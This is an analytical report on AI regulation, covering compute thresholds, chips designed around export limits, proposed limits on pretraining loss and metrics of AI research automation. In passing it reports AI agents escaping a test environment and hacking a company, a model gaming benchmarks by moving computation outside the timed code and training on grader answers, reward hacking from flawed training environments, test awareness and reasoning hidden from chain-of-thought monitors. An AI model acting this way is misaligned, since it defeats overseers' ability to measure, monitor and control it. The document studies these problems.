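### Drift, substitution or avoidance

Better algorithms could easily explain why capable models fall below the compute threshold. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 16 months, which is slower than the nine months that the Institute for Law and AI cites. Even at the slower rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when the executive order appeared in October 2023 would need only about 2 × 10^25 by December 2026, and this drift would have happened without any law.

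But efficiency doesn't explain why Anthropic's training runs were small, because a lab with better algorithms can spend the savings on a bigger run and get a still better model. Kumar and Manning put the largest training run of 2023 at 5 × 10^25 operations and long-run growth at four to five times a year. Three years of growth at the lower rate gives 3.2 × 10^27 operations in 2026, more than 30 times the compute used to train most of Anthropic's releases that year. Cost is the obvious candidate for why Anthropic released so many smaller models, since a smaller model is cheaper to run for every customer. Training also competes for chips with experiments and with serving users. In their forecast, Kumar and Manning assumed that 60% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 would go to something other than training released models.

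If the reported clarification is right, a lab couldn't have kept a model under California's line by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because both the law and Anthropic's figure include compute from both stages. A lab could still have relied more on better data, longer reasoning when the model answers, or using a larger model to train a smaller one. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly with the larger Mythos 5. If so, the total for Opus might leave out most of the compute behind its abilities.

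Deliberate avoidance looks least likely, at least for Anthropic. Its revenue is far above $500 million, so one model over the compute threshold is enough to make it a large frontier developer. Keeping its other models small would spare it only the duties that apply to each frontier model, such as the transparency report. Anthropic has also announced that it is under a threshold and asked for a lower one, which would be unwise if it were staying under on purpose. We can infer little from this about other developers, who haven't published comparable figures.

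A compute threshold can fail even when no one is trying to avoid it. During 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. California said the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish, who works for a competitor, blames reliance on the compute threshold. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

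### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A lab could measure the contribution of better algorithms by training small models with its 2023 and 2026 methods, using the same amount of compute for each. Outsiders embedded in the company could check the comparison. If the new methods accounted for nearly all the improvement, little of it could be due to substitution.

Substitution should show up in how a company divides its chips among uses. Anthropic has begun to publish this breakdown in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how much research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. A shift from training to other uses just as a law took effect would be suspicious, but less so if companies outside the law's reach made the same shift, since reasoning models have given all companies a reason to use more compute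 to run models.

An investigator would need planning documents to establish avoidance. If a company designed a run for 2 × 10^26 operations and then cut it to 9 × 10^25 after its lawyers read the statute, the cut would be hard to explain any other way. Released models staying under the threshold while internal ones go well over it would be weaker evidence, because internal models are often bigger for other reasons.

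The usual statistical test is to look for bunching just below the limit, and nobody seems to have published one for training compute. Kumar and Manning come closest. Their forecast would make a natural baseline because they fitted it to 296 models from 2017 to 2023, before any of these laws applied. It gives 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both 90% intervals). They warn that these forecasts will be too high if regulation discourages companies from releasing models that the rules cover, which they think it may. But the intervals are so wide that comparing actual counts with the forecast could miss a good deal of avoidance.

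A direct test would have the same problem. Suppose 30 models are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^25 and 10^27. By chance, about 1.5 of them should fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26. Even if no developer were avoiding the threshold, there would be about an 18% chance of finding at least three there, twice the expected number. The probability drops below 5% only at five or more. Outside estimates of compute can also be wrong by a factor of three, so outsiders can't tell which models fall in such a narrow band. The EU's AI Office may be best placed to run the test, since a draft of the EU's code of practice had developers report their training compute to the authorities but not to the public.

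### Getting more from the same count

Pistillo and Villalobos look at four groups of techniques that can make a model more capable than one would expect from its counted compute, and propose a legal remedy for each.

- Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model. They would count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because the gain in general performance becomes statistically significant at about that level.
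- Reuse, in which an existing model helps to train a new one. They would have regulators allow for a saving of up to tenfold, so a reused model with 2 × 10^25 counted operations could be treated as one with 2 × 10^26.
- Expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again. They would add back a saving of 20% to 76%.
- Heavier use of compute when the model answers. They would have regulators take this into account too, since it can stand in for a surprising amount of training.

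All four are ordinary engineering techniques that developers use to save money, so finding one in a model is no sign of evasion. The American half of the advice was written for the 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, but later laws have adopted parts of that advice. California counts all fine-tuning compute, with no 15% allowance. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model (trained to imitate it) if the computing cost more than $5 million.

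The other remedies are harder to write into law. If expansion saved 20% of compute, a model with 5 × 10^25 counted operations would be equivalent to one with about 6 × 10^25, and if it saved 76%, to one with about 2 × 10^26. Only the second figure is over California's threshold, and the savings estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. Compute used in answering is even harder to account for, because a developer may not know during training how long its customers will let the model run. Applying these corrections would mean giving up some of the simplicity, advance notice and outside verification that California's review is supposed to protect, which are also the main reasons for preferring compute as a measure.

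### Pressure to move the line

Companies have lobbied over these thresholds from the start. In 2025 an industry submission to the EU, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to raise its threshold to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 covered less capable models than lawmakers had intended. On the April 2025 estimates, the change would have cut the number of models above the threshold from about 30 to 2. The same submission acknowledges that a compute threshold can miss large gains made with relatively little compute, which is a reason not to raise it. By McCandlish's figures, a 10^26 threshold would have left most of the Claude models released in 2026 outside the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission would have had to designate them one at a time.

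Some of the submission's other complaints are fair. Under the draft guidelines, a company could have crossed the threshold by slightly modifying a model just below it. A developer might skip a minor safety fix to avoid the extra duties, so a counting rule meant to stop developers from evading the threshold could make a model less safe.

The submission also asks to change a rule for combining benchmark scores. A draft of the code of practice exempted a modified model from repeating the safety work if it scored no higher than the original on any leading benchmark of general ability, so one improved score would have been enough to end the exemption. The companies wanted the exemption to apply if the model scored no higher in a majority of relevant categories. A model could then get much better at, say, software engineering, which matters for AI acceleration, and stay exempt as long as most of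 its other scores didn't rise.

In California, opponents of SB 53 won several changes before it passed. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers, leaving only annual recommendations to the legislature. This last change may matter most if algorithms keep improving, because updating an outdated threshold now requires a new law. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can amend the compute threshold itself.

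Anthropic called a compute threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a lower one, 10^25, for models from large developers. IT之家 reports McCandlish's view that the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though it can't see their data. That makes the proposal more credible than the usual incumbent's request for regulation, but the efficiency claim is also self-praise. Small firms would be exempt only if the revenue test stays.

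A lower fixed threshold would become outdated as the old one did. Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, whereas the number above a fixed threshold keeps growing. Like Cohere's moving threshold, it would be hard for developers to plan around, but companies keep the size of their largest runs secret, and an unusually efficient model would still fall below it.

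California's advisers have started to consider limits on things other than compute. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that include a power to cap AI systems' work on their own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The experts consulted included Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the comprehension audits. Such a cap would apply to the activity people are worried about, but someone would first have to find a way to measure that activity.

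### Chips built to fit the rule

At least one company has openly designed chips to stay within American export limits. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for sales to China of any chip that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip therefore gets about the same score for a given number of 16-bit operations as for twice as many 8-bit ones. California's compute threshold does not adjust for bit length in this way.

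Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600. About a month later Nvidia had a replacement for the Chinese market, the A800, with the same score and a transfer rate of 400. It then modified its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800, which scored about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but was legal to sell because its links were slower. The rule applied only if both measures were high, so lowering one was enough to avoid it, as the cost model predicts for any rule that requires all its conditions to be met.

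The H800's slower links did put Nvidia's customers at a disadvantage in training runs that used thousands of chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and had to organize the work to reduce traffic between them, but it still built a leading model. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

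In October 2023 the department rewrote the rule and dropped the transfer rate. Any chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence, which included the A800 and H800. To stop buyers assembling the same power out of smaller chips, the department added a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring at least 1,600 also needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Below those limits, exporters had to notify the government before selling chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

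Within weeks, reports described three new Nvidia chips for China.

| Chip | Processing score | Performance density | Nearest line |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Score of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Score of 1,600 |

All three are less than 4% below a threshold that would have put them in the middle tier. Three products from one company would be a poor sample for a bunching study, but Nvidia's motive isn't in doubt, because it sold more powerful versions elsewhere and was open about designing products for China to comply with the rules.

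It's less clear that all of this was gaming. The H20's score was about 15% of the H100's, so the new rule did make the chip much weaker for training large models. But the H20 could move data to and from memory at about 4 terabytes a second, faster than the H100, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model. Reasoning models soon made running models much more important, including during reinforcement learning. The H20 was therefore more useful to AI developers in 2025 than its score would have led them to expect, partly because Nvidia had kept its memory fast, which the rule didn't measure, and partly because the technology had changed.

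In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, tried to deter this kind of design by warning that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit so that it could still do AI, she would control it the very next day. The government didn't require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, under the next administration, and by August it had agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15% of the revenue. Companies have little reason to stay well below a limit when officials use their discretion this late and then negotiate the restriction away.

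Until January 2026, the department presumed it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, at about 15,800 and 4,800. A chip that exceeds either limit still faces a presumption of refusal, whereas in 2022 a chip had to exceed two limits to fall into the stricter category. The new rule is harder to design around, but its performance limit is more than four times as high as the original.

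## What a limit on pretraining loss would miss and what it would encourage

No developer has yet agreed to a limit on pretraining loss, so there is no record of avoidance to study, as there is for limits on chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published losses for their models going back to GPT-3.5 and the first Claude, so anyone can check which of those models a limit would have stopped. A limit would have allowed some of the biggest gains in ability of the past three years. The two companies disagree about whether such a limit would make AI development safer.

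### Two curves on different scales

OpenAI's curve starts at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and falls to about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. Anthropic's curve runs from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for its strongest internal model.

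Under a limit of 0.70, these figures would still leave OpenAI room to improve, while Anthropic would have broken the limit with its first model. The comparison is meaningless because each company measures loss on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. Repetitive code is easier to predict than unusual code, so the same model could have very different losses on the two datasets.

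Anthropic's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also produces more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim (David Manheim) pointed out. Suppose a model's −log q values add up to 76 over a passage. The loss is 0.76 if the tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens, but about 0.58 if it splits the passage into 130, although the model has predicted the passage no better. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. Tokenizers probably explain only part of the gap between the companies, because Anthropic's would have to produce more than three times as many tokens from the same text to explain all of it.

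OpenAI's own series may have the same flaw. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually needs fewer tokens, which raises the average loss per token. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look like a worse predictor than it was, and the curve would look too flat after GPT-4.

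The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Ord also objects that testing on code makes recent models look better than they are, because developers now train more heavily on code. Ivanov found that open-weight models' perplexities on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated, so the choice of code may not matter much.

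The slopes of the two curves are easier to compare than their levels, but they still depend on the units, because splitting text into more tokens shrinks both the loss and any fall in it. Percentage falls avoid this problem. Between February 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic's loss fell 19%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its best internal model, and OpenAI's fell 16%, from GPT-4.5 to its own best internal model. But some of any text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, and nobody knows how much of each company's loss comes from this, so equal percentage falls could still represent unequal progress.

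### Equal loss, unequal ability

Comparing models within one company avoids most of these problems, and a loss limit looks worst in these comparisons. The table lists each model's loss and its score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column gives scores on the public index from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Losses are comparable only within a company.

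| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed while their AECI rose 22 points. Epoch AI puts recent frontier progress at 16.6 points a year, a figure Ivanov cites. At that rate, the rise was more than a year's progress, and a limit on pretraining loss could not have detected it.

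A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The public index also ranks o3 higher, and its uncertainty ranges for the two models do not overlap (131 to 139 for GPT-4.5, 144 to 149 for o3). The smaller step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.6 Sonnet is less certain, because the range for 3.6 includes the score of 3.5. The agreement between the two indices is reassuring, but they are not fully independent, since Anthropic modelled its index on Epoch AI's.

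A supporter of the limit could defend stopping GPT-4.5 if the limit is meant to restrict what a developer could build from a pretrained model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without the reasoning training that o3 had, and with that training its better base might have produced a stronger model than o3. But the limit would still have missed o3 itself.

Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period, the public index rose from 125.8 to 152.0. A limit of 0.85 set when GPT-4 appeared would not have stopped any OpenAI model in the series until 2026, and it would have missed the whole rise of reasoning models.

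Loss has been a much better guide for Anthropic's recent models. 机器之心 gives the loss and AECI score of seven of them, from Fable 5 in June 2026 to the internal model of November. The correlation between the two is about −0.95, and only one pair is out of order, with Opus 5.5 having a slightly higher loss than the August internal model but scoring 1.6 points more. Seven models from one company over half a year are a small sample, and any two quantities that both improve steadily will correlate. Loss still seems to rank models well when a company's methods change little, but a limit would have to last for years and cover several companies.

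The public also has an intuitive sense that OpenAI's better predictors have been better models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is fascinated by how well loss still matches perceived performance in real use, but stresses that it measures prediction, not success at tasks. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. A model that gains 15 points by learning to reason at length can therefore have the same loss as before.

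Kaplan still considers loss a much better guide to capability than total training compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan writes that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without training any model with more than 10^26 operations.

### An acceleration in one measure only

An acceleration threshold has to detect changes in speed, so it matters whether loss starts falling faster when capability starts rising faster. Cotra and Denain, who left the unreleased model out of their fit, place the break in OpenAI's curve in February 2026. Their headline figure is a sevenfold increase in speed, but other reasonable fits give increases of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

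Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index has a break that matches the one in OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models were emerging. OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly then. A trigger based on how fast OpenAI's loss falls would have missed the 2024 acceleration in capability and gone off in 2026, when the indices showed nothing unusual.

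In a note published on December 5, 2026, three METR researchers suggest how both records could be right. They think a model's score depends partly on how well its base predicts text and partly on how well it uses a long answer, for example by working through a problem and checking the result. Both capability indices allow long answers, so improving either ability raises the score. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. If gains came mostly from longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and more from better pretraining in 2026, the index could keep rising steadily while the loss curve bent sharply. This is a hypothesis, and METR describes such notes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. If it is right, a loss limit would restrict only one of two sources of ability.

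The break may also have a more ordinary cause than AI speeding up research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. As evidence, gw cites a description by OpenAI's Greg Brockman of a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

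The cause of an improvement in loss matters a great deal if a rule is meant to detect AI research automation, but hardly at all if the rule only limits the level of loss, because a model with a loss of 0.70 has the same predictive ability whoever or whatever discovered the method. If gw is right, anyone using a rule of this kind to detect automation would have mistaken a company that was catching up for one whose AI had begun to improve itself. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. This would separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods, though it wouldn't show whether people or AI systems had found the methods.

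In an update, METR wrote that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A rough calculation from the published points gives a fall of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and 0.043 a year from then to the internal model of November. But the drop since April is about half as large if it is measured to Fable 5.2, the best released model. A rule about acceleration would have to specify whether unreleased models count.

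The choice of trend also determines how soon a limit would take effect. OpenAI's internal model has a loss 0.032 above 0.70, the upper end of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the speed Cotra and Denain estimate for 2026, or in almost a year and a half at the earlier speed. Developers negotiating a limit at that level might therefore have very little time before it took effect.

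### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

Ivanov's estimate addresses what would happen after a limit took effect. It uses 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of the base model on text written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted it for differences in tokenizers. A regression then predicted the finished model's capability score:

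score = a + b × (base log-perplexity) + c × (release date)

The coefficient that matters for a limit is c, which estimates how much higher a model scores than another released a year earlier whose base predicts text equally well. Ivanov estimated c at 6.9 points a year (95% interval, 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved over the same period. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The 52% figure changed little when Ivanov used different text to measure perplexity. It changed more when he restricted the sample to one lab, but the new estimates' error bars still included 52%.

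If developers froze pretraining loss tomorrow and everything else continued at its usual pace, progress that would have taken one year would take about 1.9 years. At the ends of Ivanov's interval for the share, 35% and 75%, it would take about 2.9 and 1.3 years, respectively. Ivanov notes that halving the speed might be the right amount of slowdown.

The leading closed labs could improve faster or slower than 6.9 points a year. As Ivanov points out, a limit would change where companies put their effort. The developers of the 19 models were also free to improve pretraining, and if every researcher moved to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, those methods might advance faster. They might instead run into diminishing returns without better base models to build on. Some developers of open-weight models may also have learned from the output of stronger closed models, which the leading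 company could not do.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures suggest that closed labs can improve much faster at a fixed loss than Ivanov estimates, at least for a while. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 took 11 months, or about 24 points a year. Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet gained 10.5 points in eight months, or about 15 a year. Both rates are at least twice Ivanov's estimate. They cover the period when the companies first taught their models to reason at length, whereas Ivanov's sample contains only models that already did. His figure is therefore a better guide to gains from steadily refining existing methods than to gains from a major new one, which companies would have a strong reason to look for under a limit.

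The release date in the regression also picks up anything else that changed over those 18 months. If developers got better at training for the tests in the index, newer models' scores would have risen more than their capabilities, and Ivanov's figure would be too high. The sample also leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading model that was too big for Ivanov's machine.

### Progress that a limit would store up

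A company held at a fixed loss could keep finding better pretraining methods without using them in a full-sized run. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that limiting the models a company trains is an incomplete way to slow AI because this algorithmic progress keeps accumulating. If another developer stole the methods, it could apply them all at once, and the companies observing the limit would probably abandon the limit. Stein-Perlman would rather cap companies' compute or make them wait before deploying new models.

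gw's account of OpenAI in 2026 would be a mild example of the same effect, though no limit caused it. The company improved its methods for two years without a successful large run, and then its loss fell quickly over a few months. A limit that held for two years and then lifted could produce a similar jump at every company that had observed it. Pachocki's series of limits would break the jump into smaller ones if the steps between them were small.

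A developer can also make its reported loss worse without a matching drop in capability. Stein-Perlman considers this a serious weakness, and it is part of Kaplan's argument that a company gives up very little by distorting loss. Manheim agrees that deliberately sabotaging the figure would be easy, but thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Manheim still considers any limit that covers only pretraining "fundamentally insufficient", and would first halt all training until developers had agreed on rules.

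### A push towards riskier training

Kaplan's most unusual objection is that a loss limit could make models more dangerous even if every company obeyed it honestly. Companies that could not improve pretraining would apply far more intensive reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. Kaplan also expects some of what now happens in pretraining to move into the later stage, which would blur the boundary the limit depends on.

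Kaplan thinks pretraining and reinforcement learning carry different risks. Pretraining has one simple objective. In Anthropic's experience with several generations of Claude, a better-pretrained model generalizes more readily from alignment training, the part of later training that teaches it to behave well. Reinforcement learning at Anthropic uses thousands of environments, each with a task and a way of scoring the result. If the scoring in one is wrong, the model may learn to exploit the mistake, and intensive training strengthens that habit. The model can come to prioritize a high score over doing what people wanted. Kaplan links faulty environments like these to some of the alignment incidents that companies have recently reported.

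To support this, Anthropic published misalignment scores for four models that went through post-training at about the same time. The scores come from automated audits, and lower is better.

| Model, from the weakest base to the strongest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The strongest base has a score 16% lower than the weakest, and each stronger base scores lower than the one before it. Four models would fall into that order by chance one time in 24, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is not yet a reliable science of alignment. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for evaluation awareness, the tendency to recognize a test, so it may have behaved better in the audit partly because it knew it was being audited.

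The comparison also doesn't test the choice a company would face under a loss limit, between a strong base with moderate reinforcement learning and a weaker base with much more of it, aiming for roughly the same final ability. All four models went through a similar later stage and differ mainly in the size and quality of their bases. Anthropic's scores therefore bear on the first half of Kaplan's argument, that better bases are easier to align, but they don't show how much worse a model gets when a company increases reinforcement learning to make up for a weaker base.

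Companies have also been increasing reinforcement learning even with no limit on pretraining, because it works. A limit on loss would add to this existing trend, and the added risk depends on how much further companies would go. Regulators could respond by limiting reinforcement learning too, perhaps by counting the compute it uses. The rule would then have two signals, and exceeding either limit would trigger a response, so companies could no longer use the easy workaround that Kaplan describes.

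### Reasoning that overseers can't read

OpenAI fears the opposite effect. Chain-of-thought monitoring works only on reasoning that a model writes out, and a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning internally. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, its models can complete more tasks without a written chain of thought. It also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic has seen a related change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which could control what it wrote in its chain of thought, when asked to, better than earlier models could.

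Pachocki expects this to get worse between 0.68 and 0.70, where the main methods of auditing alignment would degrade further and models would be more aware that they are being tested or trained. On this view, a weaker base model with more reinforcement learning has an advantage that Kaplan's misalignment scores don't capture, because people can still follow much of what it is doing.

Kaplan accepts these findings but replies that companies can also build their monitors from stronger pretrained models, so monitoring can improve along with the models being monitored. A better monitor would help if the written reasoning were long, compressed or deliberately misleading, but much less if the model never wrote its reasoning down, because the monitor would have only the model's actions to examine. Some harmful actions are easy to recognize, but a subtle flaw in AI research might not be.

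Fable 5.2's low misalignment score is Kaplan's best evidence for strong pretraining, but its high evaluation awareness is an example of what Pachocki fears. The audit score can't show whether the model behaves well only when it detects a test. If it does, the low score results from the monitoring problem. If the model behaves equally well when it thinks nobody is watching, Kaplan is right to prefer it to a cruder model with more readable thoughts.

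A more direct test would be to train two models to the same final ability, one with a strong base and light reinforcement learning and the other with a weak base and heavy reinforcement learning. Embedded evaluators could then compare how often each model misbehaved in ordinary internal use, where it had less reason to suspect a test, and how often monitors caught it. The companies would need to test several pairs, because one faulty training environment could decide the result for a single pair. This would be expensive, but a limit on pretraining would commit the whole industry to weak bases and heavy reinforcement learning before anyone had compared the two approaches.

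## Which signals of research automation a developer can manage

A fall in pretraining loss doesn't show whether people or AI systems found the better method, so a regulator worried about automation needs more direct evidence. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, which fall roughly into experiments on AI systems, surveys of staff, and records of how a lab operates. Most of the figures would be collected by the companies themselves, which Chan and colleagues warn might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Some metrics would be much easier to understate than others.

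### Experiments on AI systems

The most common experiment is to give a model a task from AI research and score the result. Developers usually run these tests themselves, and ordinary choices about the set-up can change the score greatly. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a piece of low-level code. The company treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) and 427-fold with an experimental one. Changing the scaffold therefore moved the same model from just under the 8-hour level to far above the 40-hour level.

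A developer could therefore easily get a low score by using the weaker scaffold for official tests, though an outsider with access to the model could catch this by trying other scaffolds. Outsiders can also write tests the developer has never seen. An external partner gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the problem's five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

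Scores can also be too high. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview moved its computation outside the part of the program that the test timed, and in another it trained on the grader's answers. Anthropic found both problems by checking the transcripts and excluded the affected trials. An outsider who saw only the final scores could not have identified those trials.

Even when no one has gamed it, a benchmark score can be a poor measure of how well agents do real research. METR (2026) notes that most benchmarks on improving AI training algorithms have no human baseline, or have one that covers only 8 or 40 hours of work. Agents may be able to solve textbook problems but not improve the highly optimized algorithms that leading labs use.

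Another experimental metric is compute efficiency, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given test score. A large, sustained improvement would be a sign of faster research. A developer can influence the figure by choosing which benchmark to use and which training runs to compare, and good estimates may require extra runs that the developer has no other reason to pay for. The metric also doesn't separate the effects of better algorithms, better data and larger training runs, and some methods save more compute at larger scale.

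### Staff surveys

Surveys are cheap and can cover parts of research that no benchmark tests, but the answers depend on the wording, who answers, and what they have recently read. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a 1.3-fold increase a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they were thinking of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. A company that told its researchers about those findings before a survey would probably get lower answers, and it could defend this as good practice.

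Chan and colleagues also suggest asking how AI contributed to important decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing compute between teams. AI might have suggested the options, written the memo, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. The company has to define which decisions count, and researchers may want to understate AI's role to protect their reputations. If staff answered when they signed off on each decision, an auditor could compare their answers with documents from that time.

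### Operational records

A lab's records show what it did, which is often harder to change than what its staff say. Compute records are useful because they show how the lab divides its compute among training, experiments, customers and its own staff's use of AI. If the share for internal use rises relative to the share for customers, AI may be doing more of the research. A lab could lower the reported share for internal use by labelling a research agent's work as part of the training run it supports. An auditor with access to the computing logs could relabel a sample of jobs and compare the results with the lab's own labels.

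Restricting one use of compute can shift it to other uses. In August 2026, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work it analysed, while the allocation to other models rose 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall, which implies the total shrank by about 2%. OpenAI considers this consistent with substitution. Nobody was trying to avoid a threshold, but a trigger that counted only the most capable model's compute would have shown a steep fall while most of the chips remained in use on other models.

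Capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on compute instead of staff and other costs. It should rise as AI replaces human labour. A lab that spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75%. If compute became a third cheaper and nothing else changed, including the level of automation, the share would fall to 67%. A company could also lower it by classifying a training run as a product cost. That would be riskier than rewording a survey, because companies already report research spending for tax.

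| Signal | Who produces it | Choices that change it | Cost of making it look lower | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Developer or outside testers | Tasks, scaffold, time allowed | Low for the developer's own tests | Repeat the tests with access to the model |
| Compute efficiency | Developer | Benchmark, training runs compared | Low | Repeat smaller training runs, at some expense |
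| Staff estimates of speed-up | Developer's staff | Wording, sample, follow-up questions | Very low | Run a separate survey |
| AI's role in major decisions | Staff who make the decisions | Which decisions and kinds of help count | Low | Compare answers with documents |
| Compute by use | Developer's computing staff | How to label each job | Low for labels, high for actual use | Classify a sample of jobs |
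| Capital share | Developer's accountants | What counts as research | Fairly high | Compare it with the company's accounts |

Capital share is the hardest of these to fake, but any large training run raises it, so its link to automation is weak. Staff estimates are much closer to measuring the speed-up that people fear, but a company can lower them by changing a question it asks staff. A basket that combines the two has some resistance to manipulation and some relevance, while no single signal in the table offers much of both.

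All the metrics could also miss a sudden change. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, including 10 to choose a direction, which only people can do. If AI cuts the other 90 days to 5, the project takes 15 days, so it goes almost seven times as fast. If AI then learns to choose the direction in a day, the project takes 6 days, so it goes nearly 17 times as fast as it did originally. The records would show only that AI had taken over the remaining tenth of the work. Chan and colleagues warn about this kind of bottleneck and add that many of their metrics detect automation only after it has happened.

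### The fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey

Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold. Anthropic said it took this result seriously and that the result matched its own experience, but it concluded that AI was speeding up overall progress less than twofold.

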